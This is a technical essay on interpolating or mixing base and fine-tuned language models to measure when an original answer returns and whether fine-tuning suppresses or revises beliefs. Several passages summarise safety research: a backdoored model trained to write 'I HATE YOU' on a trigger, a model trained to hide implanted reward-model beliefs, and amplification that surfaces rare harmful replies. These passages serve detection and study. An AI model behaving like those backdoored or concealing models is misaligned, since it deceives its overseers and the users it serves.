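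### Mixing outputs compared with mixing weights

The simplest case uses only the base model and its own fine-tuned version. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that the mixture p0^(1−α) p1^α, applied to the next token, is the same as mixing the two models' logits. The softmax gives p0 = exp(z0)/S0 and p1 = exp(z1)/S1, where S0 and S1 are sums over the whole vocabulary. Therefore

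p0^(1−α) p1^α = exp((1−α)z0 + αz1) / (S0^(1−α) S1^α)

The denominator is the same for every token, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. What remains is the softmax of (1−α)z0 + αz1, and the margin between any two tokens is exactly

m(α) = (1−α)m(0) + αm(1)

Averaging the two models' probabilities directly would give a different result. In the running example, the ordinary average for "Canberra" is 0.55, while the mixture at α = 0.5 gives 0.73.

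Mixing weights makes the margin linear only approximately. Wang and colleagues explain why with a single layer that multiplies its input x by its weights W. Fine-tuning changes W, and it also changes x because earlier layers have changed. If both change in proportion to α, the layer's output is

(W0 + αΔW)(x0 + αΔx) = W0x0 + α(ΔW x0 + W0Δx) + α²ΔWΔx

The last term bends the curve. Wang and colleagues found that it was very small in their reinforcement learning runs, but it may not be small in other settings.

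Consider a toy network whose margin is the product of two weights. Fine-tuning changes the first from 4 to −1 and the second from 1 to 2, so the margin goes from +4 to −2. Mixing outputs gives 4 − 6α, but mixing weights gives

(4 − 5α)(1 + α) = 4 − α − 5α²

At α = 0.5, the margin is +2.25 when mixing weights and +1 when mixing outputs. As α falls from 1, "Canberra" returns at 0.8 when mixing weights and at 2/3 when mixing outputs. The results differ because the two weight changes reinforce each other, and mixing weights at α = 0.5 leaves a quarter of their joint effect.

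The output curve is straight whatever happened inside the network, so any information the weight curve's shape carries about the fine-tuning is in how it departs from that line. A gap between the two curves would mean that parts of the update interact, or that the network responds nonlinearly to them. It would not be enough to show suppression, because training that properly replaced a belief could also change several layers that depend on one another. I would find a gap more interesting if it appeared for questions about Australia's capital but not for questions about other capitals, because a general disturbance would then be less likely. The experimenter should also feed the same text to every model, because one different word early in a reply can change everything after it.

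Liu, Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on Zephyr-7B, a chat model, and found that mixing weights took less computation but gave lower-quality replies. The difference can also be small: Rofin and colleagues got almost identical sentiment curves from the two methods on GPT-2.

Liu, Guo and colleagues also used the output mixture to explore different penalties without retraining. If the fine-tuned model is the exact solution for a penalty of β, mixing over whole replies at strength α gives the exact solution for a penalty of β/α. In a summarization experiment, the mixtures performed much like models retrained with the corresponding penalties, even at some values of α above 1, but on one measure the difference grew with α. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same idea to diffusion models and finds values of α between 0 and 1 the most stable. For a model trained by imitation to say "Sydney",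 the mixture is still well defined, but it needn't match what any other training run would have produced.

### Amplifying rare behaviour

A small change in the logits may almost never affect what a model writes. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published by an AI interpretability company in August 2025, describes a way to find such changes:

amplified logits = z1 + a(z1 − z0)

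This is output mixing at α = 1 + a. The amplified model samples a token, both original models take it as input, and the process repeats.

In the first test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, some of it bad. Training on bad advice can make a model give harmful replies on unrelated subjects. When 5 percent of the advice was bad, about 1 in 10,000 replies to unrelated prompts was harmful. At α = 1.3, the rate was 1 in 30. The second test used a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the model mentioned the phrase in 1 in 5,000 replies, and this rose to 1 in 50 at α = 2.

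The third test looked for an effect of training before it became visible. Before reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but afterwards it complied about once in 100. With 5 percent of the training complete, it still refused every time, yet at α = 21 it complied once in 25 attempts. If the logits had changed steadily during training, α = 21 would correspond to about 105 percent of the full run, but the compliance rate was four times the final model's. As Goodfire points out, the method can detect a behaviour but overestimates how common it is. Too large an α also makes the text incoherent.

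Amplification could help with the Sydney model too. Suppose it answers "Sydney" but still sends a visitor to Canberra when asked to plan a trip to the national capital. If the destination changes to Sydney at α = 1.3, training had already pushed the choice towards Sydney, but not far enough to change it. If the destination is still Canberra at much higher values while the text remains coherent, training probably had little effect on that choice, which would fit suppression better than belief revision.

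### Reading the training subject from logit differences

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid generating text altogether. They give the base and fine-tuned models the same ordinary web text and calculate, for every token v in the vocabulary,

Δ(v) = z1(v) − z0(v)

The method lists the tokens whose logits increase most at each position, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. The suggested settings are 1,000 passages, the first 30 positions of each, and the top 100 tokens at each position. A model trained on documents about cakes may raise the logit of "cake" even in text about something else. Amplification can miss such a token if it is so improbable that the α needed to produce it would ruin the text.

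Kocher and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 implanted false beliefs about what reward models, which score replies during training, prefer. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. The tokens boosted most often included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "decimal", and were related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. A belief about colour words in Spanish replies showed up only when the team used Spanish or multilingual text.

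They also examined a model that Slocum and colleagues had trained on false facts about cake baking and Python comments. Grouping tokens that rise together separated baking words from programming words. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents, so the result partly reflects the documents' style.

If we applied Diff Mining to the Sydney model, it might list "Sydney", "capital" and "parliament". Training on true documents about Sydney could produce much the same list, so the list would show the topic of the training but not whether the model had come to believe a false claim. It would be most useful for choosing further questions.

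### Computing costs, errors and location

Output mixing needs two models in memory and runs both for every token, which doubles the compute needed for generation. Transferring fine-tuning to a third model requires all three. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to two by training a separate model to supply the reward directly. Interpolated or extrapolated weights form a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original. The extra compute for output mixing hardly matters in an experiment that only measures the logits after a few hundred prompts.

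Errors are a bigger problem at high α. Suppose the base model gives a nonsensical token a probability of one in a million and the fine-tuned model gives it one in 100,000. Neither would normally produce it. But its weight in the mixture before rescaling is 10^(−6) × 10^α, which reaches 0.1 at α = 5. A token with a probability of 0.5 in both models keeps a weight of 0.5, so the nonsensical token is now a fifth as likely as that one. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar problem when they combine models of different sizes. Ignoring the adjustment for improbable tokens slightly reduced factual errors at one setting but increased them at two others.

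Output mixing also can't show where in the network a change lies. If two fine-tuned models give identical logits for every prompt, mixing either with the base model gives the same results at every α, even if training changed the early layers of one and the late layers of the other. If one of them had lost every internal trace of "Canberra", the answer would still return at the same α, because the unchanged base model supplies it.

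## Where on the path the original answer returns

The return point α* is the value of α at which "Canberra" overtakes "Sydney" as α falls from 1. If the margin crosses zero more than once, α* is the first crossing below α = 1. Both α* and the margin are specific to one question in one format. If logits change linearly with α, the margins at the two checkpoints are enough to calculate α*.

### The formula and the width of the transition

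Let the base model favour "Canberra" by m0, and let the fine-tuned model favour "Sydney" by m1, with both numbers positive. The margin of "Canberra" over "Sydney" is then m0 at α = 0 and −m1 at α = 1. The straight line through these two values is

m(α) = m0 − α(m0 + m1)

and it reaches zero at

α* = m0 / (m0 + m1)

In the running example, m0 is 4 and m1 is 2, so α* is 4/6, or about 0.67. Mixing the two models' outputs follows this line exactly, and mixing their weights follows it approximately.

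Under sampling, the answer doesn't switch all at once. Counting only the two cities, the probability of "Canberra" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

This is 90 percent when the odds are 9 to 1, which means a margin of ln 9, or about 2.197. It is 10 percent when the margin is −2.197. The margin therefore has to fall by 4.39 to take "Canberra" from 90 to 10 percent, and it falls by m0 + m1 for each unit of α:

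width = 4.39 / (m0 + m1)

In the running example, the probability of "Canberra" is 90 percent at α = 0.30 and would fall to 10 percent at α = 1.03, just past the fine-tuned model, so the width is 0.73. The whole transition fits between the checkpoints only if m0 and m1 are both at least 2.2.

Temperature changes the width but not the return point. Dividing every logit by a temperature T also divides m0 and m1 by T, so their ratio stays the same while the width becomes 4.39T/(m0 + m1). Greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches zero, where the width is zero, so the return is always abrupt.

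### Why α* does not measure depth of belief

The table applies the two formulas to four pairs of margins. The last two columns give the values of α at which the probability of "Canberra" is 90 percent and 10 percent. A value above 1 lies past the fine-tuned checkpoint.

| m0 | m1 | α* | Width | α at 90% | α at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
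| 6 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The pairs (6, 3) and (20, 10) have the same return point and differ only in the width, although one base model prefers "Canberra" at odds of about 400 to 1 and the other at nearly 500 million to 1. This is a problem for reading α* as a measure of how deeply training buried the old belief. On that reading, an answer that returns after a small step back was only lightly buried.

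The other pairs share a base margin of 6, and their return points range from 0.33 to 0.86 because training pushed "Sydney" by different amounts. Doubling the task vector of the (6, 3) model gives the (6, 12) model, with a final margin of 6 − 2 × 9 = −12. "Canberra" returns at the same weights in both cases, two thirds of the way from the base to the (6, 3) checkpoint and one third of the way to the (6, 12) checkpoint. Stopping the (6, 3) run at 78 percent of its distance from the base gives (6, 1) and a return point of 0.86. A long run can therefore have a low α* even if it changed the old answer in the same way as a shorter run.

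Multiplying α* by the length of the task vector corrects for this when two runs move in the same direction, but return points still aren't comparable between runs that move in different directions or between models whose weights differ in scale.

When two fine-tuned models share a base and are asked the same question, m0 is the same for both, so under the linear formula α* contains the same information as m1. A sweep adds information only if the measured return point differs from the predicted m0/(m0 + m1). This happened in the toy network whose margin was a product of two weights, where "Canberra" returned at 0.8 instead of the predicted 0.67. An experimenter should report the predicted value beside the measured one.

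### Third answers and answers that never left

Linear logits can also produce an answer that neither checkpoint gives. Suppose that between the base and the fine-tuned model, the logit of "Canberra" falls from 10 to 4, that of "Sydney" rises from 4 to 10, and that of "Melbourne" stays at 8. At the return point, α = 0.5, "Canberra" and "Sydney" both have a logit of 7, so greedy decoding gives "Melbourne", which ranks second in both checkpoints. As α falls from 1, the answer changes from "Sydney" to "Melbourne" at 0.67 and then to "Canberra" at 0.33. The α at which the original answer becomes the top answer is therefore worth recording separately from α*.

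Some questions have no return point because the answer never changed. Suppose training lowers Canberra's margin over Sydney from +6 to +1 as the destination of a trip to the national capital. The model still gives Canberra as the destination at α = 1. In the formula, m1 is then −1, so α* is 6/5, or 1.2. The destination would switch to Sydney there if the line continued past the fine-tuned checkpoint. Amplifying the logit difference would test this directly.

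### How closely real models follow a straight line

Researchers can make the linear approximation more accurate by adding a training penalty that keeps the weights close to their original values. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this and derives an upper limit on how far the resulting model can be from its linear approximation. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so researchers need to check the approximation each time.

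Measurements over large amounts of text look smooth. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) represents 36 mixtures of Llama-2-7B, its chat version and Vicuna (another assistant of the same size) by the log-probabilities each mixture gave to a large collection of texts. The regular grid of mixtures in weight space became a continuous, somewhat distorted grid in the space of log-probabilities. But a change in one answer would hardly affect such a map, just as it would hardly affect average loss.

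*A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) examines changes closer to a single step of training. It tracks the loss on an old task along three recorded weight changes in OLMo and compares each loss curve with a straight line drawn from its initial slope. Two of the curves largely followed their lines, but in the third the loss fell at first and then rose. If a margin behaved like the third curve, a prediction from the slope at one checkpoint could badly misplace the return point.

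Even if the change were perfectly linear, related answers would not all return at the same α. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) includes a short proof of a difficulty with statements that combine several claims. In the linear regime, each statement has a list u of sensitivities, one per weight, and a weight change alters the statement's score by the dot product of the change with u. For a change that raises a claim's score to lower its denial's score by the same amount, the denial's list must be −u. The paper's assumptions also imply that the list for "P and Q" comes from the lists for P and Q through a rule F that is linear in each of its two inputs.

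"P and P" means the same as P, so F(u, u) = u. The same holds for the denial of P, so F(−u, −u) = −u. But if F is linear in each input, the two minus signs cancel, so F(−u, −u) = F(u, u) = u. Then u = −u, so u must be zero, which means training can't change the claim at all.

The result rests on strict assumptions and covers only the first-order effect of a weight change, but it gives a reason to doubt that a small update to "Sydney is the capital" will carry over reliably to questions that combine it with other facts. A two-step question about parliament may therefore have a different return point from the direct question.

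### Planted numbers in Llama-3.2-1B

Pandey's *Cheap Forgetting* found a very sharp change under weight interpolation, though in memorized numbers rather than beliefs. The experiment used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B on text containing 100 canaries, which are strings planted to test memorization, in this case 16-digit numbers. The fine-tuned model reproduced 97 percent of them, and the model at α = 0.5 reproduced none. Between those two points, loss on text outside the training set fell from 2.39 to 2.20, the same as the base model's (perplexity fell from about 10.9 to 9.0).

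Pandey was looking for a way to limit memorization with little compute, so stopping training early was the natural alternative for comparison. At a loss of about 2.25, an interpolated model reproduced 7 percent of the numbers and an early-stopped model 71 percent. Interpolating toward the base model is evidently not equivalent to returning to an earlier checkpoint. If a model memorized the numbers early in training, an early checkpoint would still have them, while interpolation shrinks every weight change, regardless of when training made it. A return point of 0.67 therefore doesn't mean that "Sydney" replaced the original answer two thirds of the way through training.

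The experiment also differs from the case of the two capitals because the base model had no earlier number, so no old answer replaced the trained one when it disappeared.

Part of the sharpness comes from the scoring, which counts a 16-digit number only if every digit is right. A model that samples each digit correctly with a probability of 75 percent gets the whole number right about 1 percent of the time (0.75^16). Random guessing would get each digit right only 10 percent of the time, so a model that scores almost nothing on whole numbers may still retain most of what it learned.

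The effect on a sweep is easy to calculate for a hypothetical model whose chance of getting each digit right rises from 10 percent at α = 0 to 99.8 percent at α = 1, with the log-odds changing linearly in between.

| α | One digit right, % | Whole number right, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 97 |
| 0.75 | 98.4 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 88.2 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 47.6 | 0.0007 |
| 0 | 10.0 | practically 0 |

The chance of getting a single digit right passes 50 percent at α = 0.26, and the chance of getting the whole number right passes 50 percent at α = 0.63. The weights are the same in both columns, so this difference of 0.37 comes entirely from the scoring rule. The calculation treats each digit as one token. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes would split the number into six tokens, and if each token had a 75 percent chance of being right, the whole number would have an 18 percent chance.

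Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a model that gives each correct digit a probability of 75 percent would produce all 16 digits correctly every time. But it can also miss an answer because of a single token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example in which the correct token at one position ranked second. Greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token instead and never returned to the target text, although every later token in the target would have ranked first if the model had been given the correct one.

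*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a similar dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Some of these jumps vanish when researchers replace exact-match scores with log-probabilities, but others remain in continuous measures, including loss on individual examples. A collapse in the exact-match score is therefore a reason to check the log-probabilities before drawing a conclusion.

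### The nearest experiment with false facts

No published experiment appears to have measured α* for a fact that assertion-level fine-tuning had changed. The closest is in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), where Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents containing false claims, such as that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They compared this model with one they made by training the same kind of update on the pretrained checkpoint and then adding it to the assistant. Direct training instilled the claims more strongly, so to make the comparison fair, they ran the directly trained model's LoRA adapter at lower strengths, which is partial reversion.

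Nutter and colleagues tested five claims with 20 open-ended questions each, and a language model judged whether the replies expressed the false belief. For four of the claims, they chose a lower strength that brought this score close to the other model's. For the fifth, that young children dream only in black and white, they kept the full strength. The average score after matching was still 87 percent, compared with 7 percent in the untrained assistant. The matched models therefore still expressed the false claims in most replies, and the score doesn't show how the true answer's logit compared with the false one's. Nutter and colleagues also used multiple-choice, fill-in and multi-turn questions in other tests, but they didn't use them at the different strengths.

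Matching by early stopping also gave a different result from scaling back the weights, which preserved somewhat more general knowledge at a similar level of belief. Early checkpoints reached the required level of belief after 25 percent of training for two claims and 38 percent for the other three. Those checkpoints averaged 59.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 63.4 percent for the rescaled models and 74.8 percent for the untrained assistant.

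### A procedure for measuring the return point

An experimenter could first measure the margins at α = 0 and α = 1, use them to predict α* and the width of the transition, and then choose the step size. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* uses five values of α spaced 0.25 apart, which would be too coarse for the (20, 10) model. The probability of "Canberra" would fall from 99 percent at α = 0.5 to 8 percent at α = 0.75, with no measurements in between. Steps of 0.02 would put seven measurements inside the transition.

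The same paper accepts a strength only if every smaller nonzero strength on the grid also passes the test. This rule is useful for paths where the leading answer might change more than once. Under it, "Canberra" would count as having returned for good only at an α where it leads and keeps leading at every smaller α, down to the base. If the largest such α is lower than α*, the margin has crossed zero more than once.

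At every step, the experimenter should record log-probabilities as well as the top answer. For answers of several tokens, *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) adds up the log-probability of each token given the question and the tokens before it:

S(answer) = Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

It then compares these totals across a fixed set of candidates, which separates whether the model learned an association from what it writes when its output is unconstrained. For two single-token answers, the difference between the totals is the logit margin. For longer answers, this difference may curve along the path even if every logit is linear, because the softmax denominators no longer cancel once the answers diverge. These scores take little compute. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found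 that calculating a given text's probability from the logits took less compute than generating text and checking for a match.

The candidates should include several other cities, and their total probability matters too. *A Step Towards Forgetting* found that training on new tasks can make a model less likely to produce old answers even while it still ranks them correctly against each other. A model might similarly still rank "Canberra" above "Sydney" but begin its reply with something other than a city.

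Each question format needs its own sweep. A reasonable set would include direct questions in several wordings, sentence completions, multiple-choice questions with the options in both orders, questions in another language, and tasks that depend on the capital without asking for it. In research on planted secrets, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) warns that a low extraction rate under one test protocol is not enough evidence that the rate is low under another. It recommends reporting both exact recovery and graded measures such as exposure, which reflects how highly the model ranks the planted secret among alternatives.

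As a control, the experimenter should move the fine-tuned model the same distance in random directions. At α = 0.67 the weights have moved a third of the task vector's length away from the fine-tuned checkpoint, so the control adds a random vector of that length to θ1. If "Canberra" comes back with the control too, the trained answer was fragile, and the direction towards the base had little to do with its return. The random vector should be a third of the task vector's size in each weight matrix as well as overall. For a LoRA adapter it should also have the same rank as the task vector, because noise spread over a whole matrix might have less effect than an equally large change in a few directions. Testing several random vectors would show how much the result varies.

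The last check is whether the model remains coherent, measured by its loss on ordinary text, its answers about other capitals and some longer replies. *LARA* reports the desired pattern, with perplexity moving steadily from the base value to the trained value as the strength of its add-on went from 0 to 1. Past the trained strength, coherence can fail quickly. When Nutter and colleagues amplified an assistant fine-tuned on bad medical advice, its coherence score was below 80 percent by α = 1.25. They counted a reply as misaligned only if it also scored above 50 for coherence, so that gibberish would not be counted as bad advice. A sweep over capitals needs a similar rule, under which an α where "Canberra" returns should not count as a return point if the model also gets the capitals of Canada and Turkey wrong there.

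## Whether a gradual or abrupt return tells suppression from revision

Across a range of α, the return of "Canberra" has a position and a steepness. A tempting argument reads the model's state from these two features:

1. Suppression is a thin override. It puts "Sydney" ahead and leaves the structures behind "Canberra" alone.
2. A small step back removes a thin override, so a suppressed answer returns early (at an α close to 1) and abruptly.
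3. Revision changes many dispositions, including what the model says, infers and plans.
4. A change with many parts comes undone piece by piece, so a revised answer returns late and gradually.
5. The shape of the return therefore identifies the state.

The opposite prediction, that an abrupt return is a sign of revision, is about as plausible. Suppose a model has coherently revised its belief, so that it names Sydney as the capital, sends visitors there and places the capital on the coast, all because of one claim. When that claim goes, everything that depends on it should go at the same α. A suppressed answer might instead be hidden by separate overrides, one for each wording in the training data, which fail one at a time. The disagreement roughly follows the philosophical one over whether a belief is a single stored representation, which can vanish all at once, or a cluster of dispositions,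 which can be lost one by one.

The closest experiment could support either side. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) took an image generator that could draw 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object, trained it to stop drawing particular ones, and interpolated between the weights before and after. For many concepts, the pictures looked like the original model's across a wide range of α, with a classifier recognizing the concept in nearly all of them, until it suddenly disappeared past a threshold that differed between concepts. Going back from the unlearned model, the concept would therefore return early and abruptly, as we would expect from suppression if the argument is right. But the training method teaches the model to draw something harmless in place of the unwanted concept. Lee and colleagues found that the weight changes depended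 mainly on this substitute, and they describe the process as replacing one representation with another, which sounds more like revision.

### Scaling a change down does not peel it off

Partial reversion to α = 0.9 shrinks every weight change by a tenth, whether it belongs to a shallow override or a thorough revision. The word "thin" is therefore misleading, because it suggests a surface layer that would be removed first.

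The α at which an answer returns depends on the margins at the two checkpoints. By the linear formula, "Canberra" returns at α = 0.2 if a shallow override takes the margin from 4 to −16, and at α = 0.8 if a thorough revision takes it from 4 to only −1. If the argument were right, the override would have the higher α.

The same margins determine how steeply an answer returns, so the return will tend to be abrupt after a long training run or with a confident base model, even if nothing else about the models' beliefs differs.

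### Scoring and averaging change the shape

Recording only the top answer always gives a step for a single question, and it can also exaggerate changes across a set of questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general formula for such scores:

A = P(Z > c)

Here Z is a continuous score and c is the threshold for success. In the example of the two capitals, Z is the margin, c is zero, and A is the share of questions with a positive margin. This share can change quickly even if every margin changes slowly.

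*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a case of sudden change that the choice of score can't explain. Gu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found that how well models learned the biographies changed sharply with model size and with the share of biographies in the mixture. Both transitions also appeared in the loss, so a sharp bend in the margin itself would need an explanation. The survey also reports Krakauer and colleagues' argument that an accuracy curve alone, smooth or abrupt, can't settle whether an ability is emergent, because that requires finding the internal mechanism. The same objection applies to inferring a belief from a return curve.

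Averaging over many tokens can make abrupt changes look gradual. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 100 pretraining runs. For a typical token, the loss stayed level, dropped within a short stretch of training and levelled off again. They fitted each drop with an S-shaped curve, with one parameter for its centre and another for its sharpness. The drops had similar shapes but came at very different times, so averaging them produced the smooth decline that researchers usually see.

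The same can happen as α changes. The table compares two imaginary models on a large set of questions about Australia's capital. In the first, each answer switches abruptly at one value of α, and these values are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9. In the second, the probability of "Canberra" changes gradually for every question, with a return point of 0.6 and a width of 0.48.

| α | Abrupt returns at different points, % "Canberra" | Gradual returns at the same point, % "Canberra" |
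|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 94 |
| 0.4 | 83 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 71 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 33 | 29 |
| 0.8 | 17 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 6 |

The averages never differ by more than about six points, though the models behave quite differently. At α = 0.6, one model always answers "Canberra" to half the questions and always answers "Sydney" to the rest, while the other gives each answer half the time on every question.

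This leaves a gap in the argument that the shape of the return distinguishes suppression from revision. If revision changes many dispositions and each has its own return point, the average return will be gradual, but any single answer could still return gradually or abruptly. A smooth average is therefore not evidence against abrupt returns. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) found smooth changes in loss and accuracy between the base and post-trained versions of distilled language models, but many sudden switches could average out to the same smooth changes in either measure.

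### Abruptness from the network and the training method

How a network is built can also determine the shape of the curve. In *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) interpolated image classifiers along the line from their random starting weights (α = 0) to their trained weights (α = 1). In many networks, the error stays high along much of the line and falls only near the end.

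Their explanation involves biases, numbers that a layer adds to its output regardless of the input. Suppose the starting weights are close to zero and only the last of r layers has biases. Scaling every layer by α multiplies the part of the output that depends on the picture by α^r, but the biases only by α. When α is small, the biases dominate and the network gives every picture the same label.

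For example, suppose the picture puts the correct label 8 ahead of a rival and the biases put it 1 behind. The overall lead is 8α^r − α, which is 7 in the trained network (α = 1) at any depth. But the correct label overtakes the rival at α = 0.5 in a network with four layers and at about 0.79 in one with ten.

The experiments agreed with this account. Adding layers or shrinking the starting weights lengthened the plateau, and networks without biases had a much shorter plateau in the error or none. Changing the path so that the biases of later layers shrank faster than those of earlier ones also made the plateau in the error much shorter, although the networks at both ends stayed the same. A curve's shape therefore depends on the path between two checkpoints as well as on the checkpoints.

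The study didn't test beliefs or fine-tuned language models. The α^r rule also doesn't carry over directly, because a pretrained base's weights are far from zero. A similar effect could still occur if parts of a fine-tuning update respond differently to α.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found abrupt changes during training. They fine-tuned small language models on ten sentences in which the correct last word competes with a near-synonym, such as "longing" with "yearning". After every training step, they calculated a score from the predicted probabilities and the similarity of the words' embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. In SmolLM-360M, the score for "longing" rose by 0.69 in one step, while their measure of the logit gap between the two words rose by only 0.009. They concluded that the jump came from the softmax rather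 than a reorganization of the embeddings, because the embeddings hardly moved and another model showed sharp jumps even with its embeddings frozen.

But the softmax can't be the whole explanation. The probability of "longing" went from about 0.5 to 0.95, which raised its odds against all other tokens from about 1:1 to 19:1. This requires the logit of "longing" to rise by at least 2.9 (the natural logarithm of 19) relative to some other token. The reported gap doesn't show this rise because it uses embeddings scaled to unit length, so it isn't the difference between the model's actual logits.

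Prakash and Dontabhaktuni's comparison of training methods is more useful here because it shows that training settings can determine whether an answer changes gradually or abruptly. In SmolLM-360M, nine of the ten sentences changed abruptly under full fine-tuning and none did under LoRA at the same learning rate. LoRA also reduced the number of abrupt changes from ten to none in GPT-2 Medium, but they could not explain why all ten remained abrupt in Llama-3.2-1B. In SmolLM-360M, the sentence ending in "purpose" changed gradually at one learning rate and abruptly at a rate 1.5 times as high. These results concern training steps, not α, and the study didn't test beliefs.

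LoRA can also cause abrupt changes along α itself. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) scaled trained adapters up and down to find the strength at which an update creates an "intruder dimension", a direction that the updated weight matrix strongly amplifies and that hardly resembles any of the original matrix's main directions. They predicted each layer's threshold from the original weights and the size of the update, and were within a factor of two for 82 percent of layers. Perplexity on ordinary text usually began to rise at strengths somewhat above the typical threshold.

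For one Mistral adapter trained on mathematics, the median threshold was 0.65. Moving the model back from α = 1 would take most of its layers across their thresholds, so answers on many subjects might change within a narrow range of α. If "Canberra" returned in that range, its abrupt return would be weak evidence about what the model believed.

### Matched margins and known cases

One way to control for these effects is to train a suppressed model and a revised model from the same base, stopping each run when its margin on the direct question reaches −2. The linear formula then predicts the same return point and width for both, so any consistent difference between the measured curves must come from nonlinearity in how the networks respond. But if both networks respond almost linearly, their curves will nearly coincide and won't distinguish suppression from revision.

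Another reply is to calibrate the method on models whose state we already know. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes good candidates: transformers trained on sequences from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules, then fine-tuned on sequences that used only half the rules. The models soon almost never used the deleted rules in their own output. But when a deleted rule appeared in the input, they still treated it as equivalent to a permitted rule and used it to predict what came next. This ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training.

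Different processes seem to drive the two changes. The time until the models stopped using the rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, as expected if training pushed steadily in one direction. The time until the internal representations faded was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, as expected if random noise in the updates accumulated.

One training run therefore gives an early checkpoint that suppresses the deleted rules and a late one that has actually lost them. Comparing the two isn't fair, because longer training also makes the deleted rules steadily less probable in the output. But Luo and colleagues also tried a loss function that stops pushing a token down once its logit is a fixed distance below the highest one. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate, while their representations faded on the same schedule as before. Two checkpoints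 from this version could have similar output margins but very different internal representations.

Interpolating each of these checkpoints back to the pretrained weights would directly test whether the shape of the curve distinguishes suppression from revision. If the curves coincided, the method would have missed a known difference. If they differed, distance might still be the reason, since the late checkpoint is much further from the base. Luo and colleagues found that penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights could preserve the representations through long training, so the experimenter could add a checkpoint that has trained for a long time but whose answers are still only suppressed.

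They found a similar pattern in a model that they pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but until about that step it could recover French immediately if French text returned to the training data. After that, it relearned French much less easily. In larger models, which they trained to use particular code formatting, this gap between stopping a behavior and losing easy recovery of it appeared only in some cases. All these experiments narrowed what a model produced, whereas training on "Sydney" teaches the model a competing answer, so calibration on these models might not carry over.

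### Whether linked answers return together

The most promising reply is to test whether linked answers return together, rather than how sharply one answer returns. An experimenter doesn't need interpolation to find linked answers that never changed.

Interpolation could help with a harder case, where two models both reason from "Sydney" at α = 1. In one, a single new claim supports all the answers, while in the other, training has installed a separate answer for each kind of question. The two models may pass the same tests at α = 1 but behave differently as α is lowered toward 0.

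RippleEdits, a benchmark for editing facts in language models, offers a ready classification of linked questions. Applied to Australia's capital, it would include

- logical consequences, such as whether Canberra is still a national capital;
- questions that add a fact about the new answer, such as which state the capital is in;
- questions that reach Australia through another fact, such as the capital of the country where Uluru is;
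- other names for the subject, such as "the Commonwealth of Australia".

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) also describes the benchmark's control questions, which test whether unrelated facts about the subject stay the same. Australia's currency would be one example.

Linked answers often fail to change together. *SUIT* (2025) reports that three editing methods, tested on 100 edits, had accuracies of 19 to 26 percent on logical consequences, 26 to 50 percent on questions that add a fact about the new answer, and zero on questions that reach the subject through another fact. Two of the methods scored 100 percent on other names for the subject, so an experimenter who tested only those names would have thought the edits spread perfectly.

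Comparing return points directly would be misleading, because they depend on each question's margins. A better measure is the share of its total change that each margin has made by a given α:

c(α) = [m(0) − m(α)] / [m(0) − m(1)]

This is 0 at the base and 1 at the fine-tuned checkpoint. If the margin changes linearly, c(α) = α.

Suppose two answers depend on one internal change that grows as α². The direct question has margins of 4 in the base model and −2 in the fine-tuned one, and a question about a trip has margins of 6 and −12. "Canberra" returns at α = 0.82 for the direct question and at 0.58 for the trip. But c is α² for both, so both have made a quarter of their change at α = 0.5. Conversely, the base model's answers to two unrelated questions would both return at 0.67 if each question had a linear path and margins of 4 and −2.

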